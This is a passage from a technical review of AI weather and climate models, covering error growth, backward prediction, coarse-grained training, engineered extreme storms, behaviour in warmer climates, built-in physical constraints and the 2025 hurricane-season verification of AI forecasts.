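| GraphCast | Yes on GPUs, weaker on CPUs | About 15 days on GPUs, 17 on CPUs |

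GraphCast came closest to ICON in how fast the differences grew, but its differences were spread evenly over the map instead of following the rain. Selz and Craig attribute them to numerical noise, probably because GPUs calculate at reduced precision and the rounding errors were larger than the tiny differences under study. Measuring only the growth rate would have wrongly suggested that GraphCast reproduces the physics behind that growth.

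Coarse resolution does not fully explain the failure, since ICON still showed the main features with grid points 80 kilometres apart. At that spacing, its fields were about as smooth as those of most of the AI models. Design does not seem to explain it either, because the six models differ greatly in size and architecture. NeuralGCM failed even though it contains a solver for the equations of motion.

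*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* tested four probabilistic models in their normal mode, in which noise inside the model creates the differences among forecasts. In all four, the differences moved to larger scales over time, as they should. The paper also reports that AI models poorly reproduce the fast early growth of these differences, but the evidence for this is narrower. From the first step, the forecasts of GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3 differed as much as they could at wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, so the differences had no room to grow. Only NeuralGCM started with small differences at that scale, and it did not amplify them.

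All three studies used forecasts from 26 June 2021, which Selz and Craig chose for its strong thunderstorms over North America. The date is unlikely to explain the result, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same slow growth in forecasts started every month for two years.

Nobody can observe the butterfly effect directly, since that would take a second Earth that differs from ours by one tiny disturbance. These studies instead compare AI models with another model, backed by theory. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that disagreement with such a model does not by itself make an AI model wrong. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question. Their position seems stronger, because physics-based simulations at very different resolutions agree with each other and with the theory, while the AI models disagree among themselves and some give different results on different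 types of processor.

### Predicting yesterday from today

The reversed network of Hassanzadeh and colleagues was skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. Running the equations of the atmosphere backwards, by contrast, fails because mixing destroys fine detail. Suppose mixing reduces the amplitude of a ripple in temperature to a hundredth in a day. It then reduces a ripple half as long to a hundred-millionth. Run backwards, the same equations magnify the shorter ripple by a factor of a hundred million each day, along with any error in it, even one too small to measure.

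A network that predicts the past makes a statistical estimate rather than running equations backwards, and that estimate can be skilful even where reversing the equations is hopeless. Suppose a temperature anomaly loses 20 per cent of its size each day, while random disturbances keep the long-term variability constant. If today is 5 degrees warmer than normal, the best estimate for both tomorrow and yesterday is 4 degrees above normal, with the same expected error, even though the decay runs only forwards. Skill at predicting the past is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned false physics.

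Tests like Hakim and Masanam's have shown that AI models learn some atmospheric dynamics, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not think the models learn the weather as one might learn a video, which plays as easily backwards as forwards. The group's own results also suggest that what the networks learned has a direction in time. The past was consistently harder to predict than the future, most of all in the tropics, where moist processes are strongest. In early results, networks run far into the past became unstable or unphysical, though much more slowly than the equations would. The same pattern appeared in networks trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, so it is not an artefact of how ECMWF makes ERA5.

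### Why coarser data can give better forecasts

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect, the models' skill at predicting the past and much of their forecasting skill to one cause, coarse-graining, which means that the training data leave out small features, short time intervals and some variables altogether. To vary how much was missing, they used the Lorenz 96 system, the toy atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks with the same design and the same squared-error score, six to predict the future and six to predict the past. The networks otherwise differed only in whether their training data included the fast variables and how far apart in time the states were.

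| | Slow variables only, long interval | All variables, shortest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Error in forecasts of the slow variables | Small | About seven times larger |
| Predictions of the past | Skilful | Blow up |
| Growth of tiny errors | Slow, at the same rate for all sizes | Fast, and faster for smaller errors |

The network with the most complete data behaved most like the true system but made the worst forecasts. It also had to predict the fast variables, and any small mistake in them grew quickly and spread to the slow ones. The network that was given only the slow variables learned the average effect of the fast ones and avoided the errors that came from predicting them. Physics-based models also represent small processes by their average effect, but they use formulas that people designed in advance, and those formulas are a leading source of the models' errors.

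This experiment also weighs against the idea that tiny differences stay small because the squared-error score encourages smoothing, since all twelve networks used that score and some still reproduced the fast growth. Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but they had suggested that the problem is the errors in ERA5 and similar reconstructions. Those errors are far larger than the tiny differences in the test, so the data contain no examples of how nearly identical states diverge. Lorenz 96 and PlaSim provide training data without such errors, yet the fast growth still disappeared when the data were coarse. In ERA5, both the errors and the coarseness may contribute.

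Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a real weather model by running each of Pangu-Weather's four networks by itself. As the time step shrank from 24 hours to one, tiny errors grew faster and more like those in ICON, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour step but only 2.0 days with the one-hour step.

This result is harder to interpret than the toy experiment. The one-hour network has to run 24 times to forecast one day, and each run adds its own errors, which could account for much of the lost skill even if the physics is no better. The more realistic growth is not fully convincing either, because the differences at the smallest scales became larger than is physically possible and the early growth was not always strongest where rain fell. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore do not claim that the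 one-hour network has the real butterfly effect. But more steps alone don't seem to produce the fast growth, since networks given only the slow variables in the toy system mostly lacked it even at the shortest time step.

### Does the missing error growth matter?

If this account is right, improving a model's accuracy can conflict with making it more physical. Developers who choose the version that scores best may then end up with one that responds less realistically to small changes. A long record of accurate forecasts would not reveal this problem, and might even result from it.

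The absence of this error growth may also be useful. A model that magnifies errors in individual clouds doesn't help a forecaster predict where next week's storms will be. Many developers of physics-based models similarly remove sound waves from the equations, because they take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms ordinary forecasts. On average, the effect would start to dominate only if forecasters reduced the uncertainty in their starting data to about a tenth of its present level.

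But the comparison with sound waves is imperfect, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out, because much of what matters for weather and climate happens in small, fast motions. Selz and Craig suspect that these motions matter most in certain rare situations, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone turning into a mid-latitude storm. Forecasts for places downstream sometimes fail badly in these situations. An AI ensemble might then show too little uncertainty just when users most need a warning. Neither group has tested this. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also leave open whether coarse-graining contributes to AI models' trouble with gray swans.

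Restoring the butterfly effect would be difficult. Selz and Craig suggest training a probabilistic model on physics-based forecasts that start from almost identical conditions. They expect such a model to work only for initial differences of the size it was trained on, and to be of little use for practical forecasting. It would also learn to imitate the physics-based model rather than the atmosphere.

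### Manufactured extremes

Researchers can also use idealised experiments to create extreme events that are absent from the historical record. Hakim and Agrawal created a Sandy-like version of Hurricane Fiona using NeuralGCM at its coarsest resolution, 2.8 degrees between grid points. An algorithm adjusted the starting state a thousand times, each time calculating which small changes would most lower the pressure two days later at a point off the US East Coast. A penalty discouraged large changes. In the ordinary forecast, Fiona had a central pressure of 976 hectopascals near Nova Scotia. In the altered forecast, it merged with a dip in the jet stream and deepened to 919 hectopascals. Four other hurricanes also became deeper than Sandy.

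The altered storm's exact strength means little because it depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted. Fiona reached 940 hectopascals, the same as Sandy, with a penalty five times larger, and 896 with no penalty. Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that the choice of weight is arbitrary. They tried 1,000 random changes of similar size, and none produced anything like the designed storm, so it is probably very unlikely, but they can't attach a probability to it.

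A search of this kind also tends to find a model's mistakes. If NeuralGCM makes storms too deep after some unusual arrangement of winds and temperatures, the algorithm will move towards that arrangement. Hakim and Agrawal needed a second penalty to stop noise from building up in the starting state. When they ran the altered state in two finer-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, they found similar storms, with pressures below 930 hectopascals. That makes it less likely that the result depends on resolution, but all three versions share a basic design and were trained on the same reanalysis. None of them represents the core of a hurricane well. In the ordinary forecast, Fiona's pressure stayed around 985 to 990 hectopascals for most of the first day and a half, while the real storm was at 930 to 935.

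A stronger check is to give the altered state to a model built differently. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve Pacific cyclones in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*. They used the AI model FuXi to find the starting errors that would most disturb each forecast after five days, then added the same errors to WRF, a physics-based model with a similar grid spacing. The errors grew faster than random ones in both models, which supports the earlier finding that AI models handle the growth of normal-sized errors fairly well. However, the team changed only wind and temperature, because AI models still have difficulty with moist processes, so the result is better evidence about cyclones' paths than about their strength.

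Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, gave the AI model a smaller role, using it to help find examples of extremely rare heatwaves in PlaSim. They started 400 PlaSim simulations in early July and paused them at regular intervals. At each pause, an AI model trained on 100 years of PlaSim output forecast which simulations were heading towards a heatwave in August. The method copied these and stopped many of the others. To keep track of probabilities, it gave each copy less weight, so if it split one simulation into four, each copy counted for a quarter as much.

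With 400 simulations, this method correctly estimated the strength of heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years, which the team checked against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations. A set of 400 ordinary simulations gave reliable estimates only for heatwaves as rare as about once in 50 years. When the team used the AI model alone to produce 50,000 summers, its estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. The model was still accurate enough for choosing which simulations to copy. A poor choice would waste computing time, but PlaSim would still produce every heatwave, and the weights would correct for the copying.

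Manufactured events could fill the gap that case studies leave, but only if researchers know what the correct forecast is. Theory provides the answer for some experiments. A hurricane without moisture must decay, and air that starts to flow into a low must turn. But theory can't determine whether an altered Fiona should reach 919 or 940 hectopascals. For that, researchers need a detailed physics-based model, preferably several developed independently, and even these rely on approximate formulas for clouds that may be least reliable in the most violent storms. Lancelin and colleagues could check their method so thoroughly only because PlaSim's results were correct by definition. They leave open how closely its rare heatwaves resemble real ones. If an AI weather model and PlaSim gave different forecasts for a heatwave that occurs once in 10,000 years, no observed event would show which was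 right.

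## Changed climates and built-in physical constraints

Nobody can check forecasts for a future climate against observations, so researchers compare AI models with physics-based simulations or test them on colder past decades. When the models do badly in these tests, researchers often propose building physical laws into them.

### Forecasts for 1955 and 2049

In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in three climates without retraining them. They started a ten-day forecast on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. For 1955, which was about 1.4 degrees colder than 2023, the starting states came from ERA5. For 2023 they came from ECMWF's operational analysis, and for 2049 from a physics-based climate simulation in which the world is 1.5 degrees warmer than in 2023. The team evaluated each forecast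 against the dataset that supplied its starting state.

Errors in surface air temperature were about as large for 2049 as for 2023. They were larger for 1955, though the forecasts were still skilful. Sparser starting data may explain part of that difference, since ERA5 has about 5,000 land observations a day for 1955, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 for the decades after 1979.

The models also drifted. The table shows how far the global average temperature had moved away from the reference after ten days, in degrees.

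| | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 | about 0 | −0.4 |
| GraphCast | +0.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Pangu-Weather cools by 0.3 degrees even in the present climate, so the warmer climate added about 0.4 degrees of cooling, the same as in AIFS. In ten days, both models therefore lost more than a quarter of the warming between 2023 and 2049. GraphCast's global average makes it look better than it is, because its cooling over land and its warming over the tropical oceans cancelled out. In all three models, the cooling over land was strongest roughly where 2049 differed most from 2023, which suggests that they were returning to the climate they had learned. They also cooled the air over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice, and none of the three receives sea ice as an input.

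Rackow and colleagues describe the skill of the forecasts as astonishing, and it does show that the networks can handle weather against a warmer background. But over ten days, most of the warmth comes from the starting state. The scores are also averaged over every day of the year, so they are weak evidence about record heat in a warmer world. Developers had fine-tuned AIFS and GraphCast on data from ECMWF's physics-based model, and the 2049 simulation used a version of the same model, which may have helped the two networks. The drift is unlikely to come from mixing datasets, because when the team took both the starting states and the reference from the simulation, a strong cold bias appeared in 2049 but not in 2020 or 2025.

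### One storm in three climates

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, studied a single storm. In February 2017, a long band of moist air brought heavy rain to northern California and contributed to damage at Oroville Dam, which forced more than 150,000 people to leave their homes. The team forecast the storm from its real starting state, from a version cooled to late nineteenth-century temperatures, and from one warmed to late twenty-first-century temperatures under high emissions. They took the temperature changes from 20 climate models and used MPAS-A, a physics-based model with a three-kilometre grid over California, as a reference.

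In the future climate, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast kept most of the added warmth throughout the storm, while the original FourCastNet and its successor SFNO lost nearly all of it within 24 hours. MPAS-A increased the water vapour over the dam by 4 and 6 kilograms per square metre at the storm's two peaks. The AI models generally added less, and SFNO added almost none. For the smaller change between the pre-industrial and present climates, all the AI models except SFNO came close to MPAS-A's increase of about 1 kilogram per square metre, or 5 to 6 per cent.

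The starting states explain part of the failure. In these runs the team changed only the temperature, which upset the hydrostatic balance. FourCastNet and SFNO therefore received temperatures from one climate and pressure surfaces from another, and they seem to have relied on the pressure surfaces. When the team adjusted the pressure surfaces to match the warmer air, both models kept more of the warming, and SFNO's map of the warming resembled MPAS-A's.

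But the same adjustment made Pangu-Weather and GraphCast worse, although it made their starting states more physical. The reason is unclear. A small neural network had estimated some of the adjusted fields, such as surface pressure, and errors in those estimates may have contributed. The models may also have learned links between height, temperature and moisture that hold only in the present climate.

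The study also included 540 forecasts from variants of FourCastNet. At the storm's first peak, these forecasts showed a statistically significant increase in moisture since pre-industrial times, while 21 runs of MPAS-A did not. A larger ensemble reduces random noise in the estimate, but it does not correct the estimate if the network has learned the wrong response to warming.

### Eight models and a warmer ocean

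By 2026, researchers were using AI models to simulate several decades at a time. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from six groups, all built or adapted for long simulations. The models could be trained only on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014. Each then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, given the observed sea temperatures and sea ice. Researchers don't expect such a run to match the weather on a particular day, so the comparison covers averages, trends and variability.

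Carbon dioxide was excluded as an input. Its concentration rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it, and learn when particular events, such as a major El Niño, happened instead of what caused them.

Over the historical period, most of the AI models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, but the errors were measured against ERA5, which only the AI models had trained on. They also reproduced the main effects of El Niño. The group then repeated the simulations with the whole ocean surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer. In GFDL-CM4, as in physics-based models generally, the air over the ocean warms about as much as the water, and the land warms more.

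| | Sea temperatures supplied over land | Response to oceans 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | None; learned land values instead | Land warms more than ocean |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the sea, and also raised by 4 degrees | Land warms more than ocean |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Fixed averages, not raised | General warming, without the extra warming over land |
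| cBottle, MD-1.5 | Fixed values, not raised | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |
| ACE2.1 | None; predicts its own land values | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |

It is clearly implausible for land to cool in response to a warmer ocean. Part of the problem may be the input values used over land. Every network needs a sea temperature value even where there is no sea. In cBottle and MD-1.5, that value stayed fixed while the sea warmed, which produced a pattern that was not in their training data. DLESyM had an advantage because the experiment also raised its input values over land. But ACE2.1 had no such fixed values and still cooled the land, so the treatment of land does not explain everything.

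A warming of 4 degrees is extreme, and Henn and colleagues point out that a model could fail this test and still be useful in a climate close to today's. But models that looked similar on many historical measures produced results that differed in sign, which their average errors and their response to El Niño would not have revealed.

### The right trend for the wrong reason

In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the trends in these simulations. In ERA5, the land warmed by 0.96 degrees between 1981 and 2014. It warmed by 0.63 to 1.06 degrees in nine in ten runs of the physics-based models, while the range for the AI models was −0.28 to 1.18 degrees. Across the measures of temperature and moisture, the AI models' spread was two to six times as wide as that of the physics-based models.

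The model cBottle shows that a good record can be misleading. Its land temperatures were on average only 0.04 degrees too cold for the training years, but 0.85 degrees too cold for 2015 to 2024, because the model fell back towards its long-term average. The contrast is even sharper for the quasi-biennial oscillation, a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator. The correlation between cBottle's winds and ERA5's was 0.98 up to 2014 and −0.1 from 2015.

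cBottle generates each state separately from the date and the monthly sea temperatures, so it has no memory with which to carry the oscillation forward. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it was using the pattern of sea temperatures to look up the winds of the training years. A researcher who had examined only those years would have seen more than three decades of excellent agreement.

Other successes are less obviously doubtful. Most of the AI models cooled the stratosphere, as happened in reality. In physics-based models, this cooling comes from changes in carbon dioxide and ozone, but the AI models had no information about either. They had probably learned that a cooler stratosphere goes with warmer seas. That association would lead to errors if the ozone layer recovered while the seas kept warming.

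Giving a model carbon dioxide as an input does not solve the problem. Suppose that

land warming = a × ocean warming + b × rise in carbon dioxide

where the last two are scaled so that both went from 0 to 1 over the training period, at the same pace. Then every pair of a and b with the same sum fits the past equally well. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, land warms by 0.9 degrees, and with a = 0 and b = 0.9 it does so too. This is underspecification again, and the data cannot resolve it because the two causes never moved apart.

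Baxter and colleagues separated the effects of carbon dioxide and ocean warming by holding carbon dioxide constant while the oceans warmed as observed. In physics-based models, the land still warmed by 0.60 degrees, about two-thirds of the 0.90 in the full simulations, although the runs behind the first figure also held other influences, such as aerosols, fixed. In ACE2-ERA5, an earlier relative of ACE2.1 that does use carbon dioxide, the warming over land disappeared. The model had reproduced the right trend, but nearly all of it depended on the carbon dioxide input, when most should have come from the warming oceans.

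*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes another version of ACE2, trained on output from a physics-based model with one, two and four times the present carbon dioxide. It reproduced the climate at three times the present level, including the changes in extreme rainfall, although that level was not in its training data. But when researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, its atmosphere broke the conservation of energy by reaching the new climate within about 90 days, although the ocean beneath it should have taken much longer to warm.

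The developers then added simulations in which carbon dioxide and ocean temperature varied independently, which ERA5 can't provide because there is only one historical record. The retrained model separated the two effects much better, including in combinations they had kept out of the training data, and it needed about a quarter fewer training samples than either of the earlier versions. The training simulations came from a physics-based model. Beucler and colleagues note that agreement with held-out simulations shows that the AI model imitates the physics-based model well, but it does not show how the Earth would respond.

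### What a constraint guarantees

Take one of the simplest constraints, which keeps the total mass of air correct. The weight of the air above a place determines its surface pressure, so, leaving water vapour aside, conserving mass means keeping the global average of surface pressure at a known value P. Let pᵢ be the pressure that the network predicts in grid cell i, and aᵢ the cell's share of the Earth's surface. After each step, the model applies the correction

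pᵢ′ = pᵢ + (P − Σ aⱼpⱼ)

The shares add up to 1, so the new global average is exactly P. This is true whatever the network predicted, even in a storm unlike any on record, so it doesn't need test cases to support it.

Suppose the true pressure is 1,000 hectopascals everywhere except within 200 kilometres of a storm's centre, where it is 960. The network predicts a storm of the same size in the wrong ocean, with a pressure of 980. Such a storm covers about 0.025 per cent of the globe, so the predicted global average is too high by about 0.00025 × 20, or 0.005 hectopascals. The correction lowers the pressure by that amount everywhere, which leaves the storm in the wrong ocean and still 20 hectopascals too weak. Because the correction is uniform, it doesn't change the differences in pressure between places or the winds that would balance them.

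Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2's built-in constraints conserve the global mass of dry air exactly and close the global water budget. Henn and colleagues' list of changes in ACE2.1, a variant of ACE2, does not include removing these constraints. They apply just as well in the experiment where ACE2.1 cooled the land when given a warmer ocean, since neither concerns temperature.

### Formulas and penalties

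Constraints can also act at each point on the map, which leaves the network less freedom. Zanetta, Nerini and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity*. Their network post-processed (statistically corrected) a physics-based model's forecasts of temperature, humidity and pressure at 131 Swiss weather stations. One version, with a hard constraint, predicted temperature, pressure and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air would start to condense), and fixed formulas computed relative humidity and water vapour content from them. Another version predicted all five quantities and had a soft constraint.

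The constrained approach gave consistent forecasts without losing accuracy, and it helped most when there was little training data. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the approach helps when the training data has no examples of the relevant conditions. The formulas also don't determine which consistent forecast is correct. With a dew point of 20 degrees, they give a relative humidity of 55 per cent at an air temperature of 30 degrees and 32 per cent at 40. If the real temperature is 30 degrees, a forecast of 40 degrees and 32 per cent still satisfies the formulas, even though its temperature is ten degrees too high.

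A built-in formula can even do harm if it is too crude. Subramaniam and colleagues tried to impose hydrostatic balance on a global AI weather model with only six levels above the lowest one. Their hard constraint worked upwards from 850 hectopascals, computing the temperatures layer by layer:

T₂ = 2M − T₁

T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures at the bottom and top of a layer, adjusted for moisture, and M is the average temperature implied by the layer's thickness. The formula assumes that M is exactly halfway between T₁ and T₂. If M is actually 1 degree away from that midpoint, T₂ is wrong by 2 degrees, and the error passes to the next layer with its sign reversed. Between 250 and 100 hectopascals, the mismatch in ERA5 is typically about 2 degrees, which would make T₂ wrong by about 4. The attempt failed because the formula described the atmosphere badly on such a coarse grid, even though the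 forecasts would have satisfied it for every input.

The team then used a soft penalty that applied mainly to large imbalances. The strictest version gave the best forecasts for 2017 and 2018, even though the penalty made single-step forecasts worse. At 850 hectopascals, the error in the height of the pressure surface took about a day longer to reach 60 metres, but temperature forecasts hardly improved. In a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Irma, the penalised model produced stronger winds on the storm's eastern side, but both versions placed the centre too far to the north-east.

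These gains were measured on one hurricane and on new dates from years the team had also used to monitor training. They do not show that the penalty helps with unprecedented storms, and the removal experiment with FourCastNet gave some reason to doubt that enforcing a balance would help.

### Balance as a repair

A stronger case for physical constraints comes from models left to run for months, when accumulated errors push them into states unlike their training data. FourCastNet 3 usually becomes unstable within a year. In *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an initial 20 runs. In all of them, the hydrostatic imbalance in the model's output exceeded a fixed threshold at least 58 days before the run failed. When the imbalance crossed that threshold, the global surface temperature was typically still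 close to normal.

Their method, HADRIAN, does not change the forecasts until the imbalance crosses the threshold. From then on, it moves the heights of the upper pressure surfaces slightly towards balance at every step. It also limits the surface temperature and the wind in the tropical stratosphere if they leave their usual range. All 40 corrected runs stayed stable for two years, while all 40 uncorrected runs failed. Each pair of runs was identical until the correction began, so the correction must have kept the runs stable.

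The team also switched off one part at a time in 20 of the runs. None survived without the hydrostatic correction, and only eight survived without the wind limit, so restoring balance was necessary but not always sufficient.

The results for other models are mixed. A preliminary version of HADRIAN improved the long runs of GraphCast, GenCast, AIFS and Aurora, though each improvement was seen in only a single run. FuXi departed from ERA5 sooner with the correction than without it. In Pangu-Weather, the whole air column cooled and shrank together, and the Arctic seasons largely disappeared. Temperature and thickness stayed consistent with each other, so HADRIAN would never have switched on.

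A stable run can also be wrong about a changing climate. HADRIAN's limits come from ERA5 data for 2000 to 2015. The surface limit applies to averages over whole rows of latitude, so general warming would trigger it, but a local heatwave hardly would. Five corrected runs continued for 50 years without visible drift, but FourCastNet 3 receives no information about greenhouse gases or sea temperatures, and by 2023 the real world was already warmer than these runs.

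### Hybrids with a physics-based core

NeuralGCM gives physics a larger role. Its solver computes the large-scale motion, and its neural network replaces the parameterisations. The network is trained while coupled to the solver, so training optimises their combined forecasts.

Of the approaches in this section, NeuralGCM's has the best results in a changed climate. With a warmer ocean, NeuralGCM warmed the land more than the sea, as GFDL-CM4 did. Baxter and colleagues found that when they used the observed ocean warming, NeuralGCM's response on land was the closest to that of physics-based models. They link this to its solver, which carries heat from the ocean over the land.

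NeuralGCM differs from the other models in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to the solver. A fairer test would train the same network with and without the solver. Some agreement with physics-based models is also expected because NeuralGCM shares their equations, and there are no observations of an ocean 4 degrees warmer to check against. NeuralGCM also did not produce a regular quasi-biennial oscillation, and Baxter and colleagues had to hold its average surface pressure fixed to keep their long runs stable.

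The network inside a hybrid can still encounter conditions it was not trained on. The developers of CliMA, a hybrid climate model, use learned components mainly where they expect the data to cover future conditions. Beucler and colleagues give the example of snow. The conditions that a mountain will have in a warmer world probably exist today at lower altitudes or latitudes, so training data from many places may already include them. This applies the idea behind translocation to model design. The argument is weaker for clouds, because carbon dioxide affects them directly as well as through temperature, and past observations do not separate the two effects. CliMA therefore calculates radiation with physical equations and trains parts of its cloud model on detailed simulations.

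### Physics-based models under the same standard

The equations in a physics-based model still hold beyond the historical record. Air at 40°C can hold about 1.7 times as much water vapour as air at 30°C, even in a place that has never been that hot.

But how much of that vapour falls as rain, and where, depends on the parameterisations of clouds and turbulence. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues point out in *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) that these parameterisations include many relations fitted to limited observations, and that increasingly complex climate models risk being overfitted to the present climate. Scientists also designed many of the formulas for grids of 100 to 1,000 kilometres. These formulas assume that clouds are much smaller than a grid cell, which is false for large storm clouds on a ten-kilometre grid. A physics-based model can therefore also be used outside the range it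 was tuned for.

A physics-based climate model's guarantees have the same limit as an AI model's. Conserving energy does not determine how much sunlight clouds will reflect in a warmer world, and climate models that obey the same laws still differ widely on how much warming would result from doubling carbon dioxide. Beucler and colleagues note that nobody can check these models against a climate that has not occurred. This is a sharper form of the older argument that no model of the Earth can be verified.

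Physics-based models also have errors in the climate we have observed. Baxter and colleagues found that these models warmed the upper air in the tropics almost twice as fast as in ERA5 and missed most of a change in the summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe. On one measure of that change, ERA5 had a trend of 3.7 metres per second over 34 years, while nine in ten physics-based runs fell between −1.0 and 1.8. The AI models were hardly better, with a range of −0.9 to 2.2, although the change was in their training data. AI and physics-based models may therefore share an error when they agree about a future climate.

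Watson-Parris and colleagues propose testing both kinds of model on the same terms. Their benchmark reserves all observations after 2015 for testing and requires models to simulate three past climates: a warm period 127,000 years ago, the last ice age and the world of 6,000 years ago. AI models must also train on a physics-based model's simulation of the past and predict its simulation of the future, which is already known. Results for the ancient climates are harder to interpret because temperatures then have to be inferred from indirect traces, which become less certain the further back they go.

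## What forecasts issued in real time add

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far after the weather had happened. Even when a storm was not in a model's training data, they knew its outcome when they chose the event, the model version and the reference data, and they did not have to publish disappointing results. Publishing forecasts in advance prevents researchers from making these choices to suit the outcome, and it puts failures on record along with successes.

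Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model on last year's storms. The versions are equally good, but luck makes their average errors vary with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The best-scoring version will look about 12 per cent better than it is, and this advantage will disappear in next year's forecasts. A careful team can avoid the problem by fixing everything beforehand, but outsiders usually can't check that it did.

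### Keeping score of every storm

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position and strongest wind of every tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts, and those of the models its forecasters used, with a final reconstruction of each storm. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules and the results for 2025. It compares models only on cases that all of them forecast, so missing forecasts for hard cases can't improve a model's score. If a model's latest run finishes too late for forecasters to use, the report scores an earlier run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength.

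Under the rules, a forecast counts only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time it predicted. The scores therefore would not penalize a model that kept predicting hurricanes that never formed.

### Google DeepMind's first season

Google DeepMind's cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, first ran in real time in 2025. It produced 50 forecasts at a time, and the NHC scored their average. The table gives average errors in the Atlantic one, three and five days ahead. HCCA is a weighted blend of several models that corrects for their past errors, and HAFS-A is a regional physics-based model designed for hurricanes. The baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms typically behaved.

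| | Track error (km): 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Wind error (m/s): 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 49 | 123 | 321 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| NHC official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| HCCA | 58 | 162 | 301 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| HAFS-A | 84 | 198 | 334 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 | 190 | 323 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 18.2 |
| GFS | 85 | 238 | 671 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
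| Baseline | 164 | 544 | 794 | 7.0 | 15.9 | 19.2 |

DeepMind's three-day track error was 18 per cent smaller than the NHC's and about half that of GFS. At five days, the NHC's track error was slightly smaller. DeepMind's model roughly matched the NHC on wind. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the NHC's five-day track forecasts by 22 per cent, but its wind error was 8.6 metres per second, compared with 7.3 for the NHC and 6.2 for HAFS-A.

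These are impressive results for a new model, but they come from few storms. The Atlantic had 13 in 2025, and DeepMind's model was not available for the first two. The 103 three-day track forecasts therefore come from at most 11 storms, too few to put a tight bound on any failure rate.

ECMWF's AI model had smaller track errors than the NHC in 2025 but did much worse than DeepMind's on wind, with essentially no skill in forecasting strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The difference probably comes largely from the training data. ERA5 makes the winds of tropical cyclones too weak, but DeepMind's model learned from a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms as well as from global weather. Using AI instead of physics doesn't fully explain the poor wind forecasts, since ECMWF's physics-based model barely beat the baseline on wind either.

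In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a statistical correction for its single AI forecast. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that it cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. The developers already knew how strong those storms had been, so the correction still needs to be tested on new ones. ECMWF was still testing it on the AI ensemble.

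### Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of about 82 metres per second, which tied the record for an Atlantic landfall. It was hard to forecast because the winds steering it were weak, model forecasts differed widely, and nobody knew how quickly it would develop. Brad Reinhart, a senior hurricane specialist at the NHC, reviewed the forecasts in slides. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm, the NHC predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. The NHC's track forecast four days ahead was off by only 20 kilometres.

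Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than any other model, and about as accurately as the NHC or slightly more so. The NHC predicted storm strength better than every model up to four days ahead. The two records are not independent, though. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that DeepMind's forecasts gave the NHC's forecasters extra confidence to predict such a violent storm so early.

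Melissa is better evidence than a storm picked afterwards, because DeepMind's forecasts were available while the other models still disagreed. But storms this strong had occurred before. Melissa's central pressure of 892 hectopascals was higher than those of Gilbert in 1988 (888) and Wilma in 2005 (882), and its peak winds tied those of Allen in 1980, as The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* notes. The forecasts therefore do not show how DeepMind's model would have done if it had been trained without strong cyclones, as one version of FourCastNet was.

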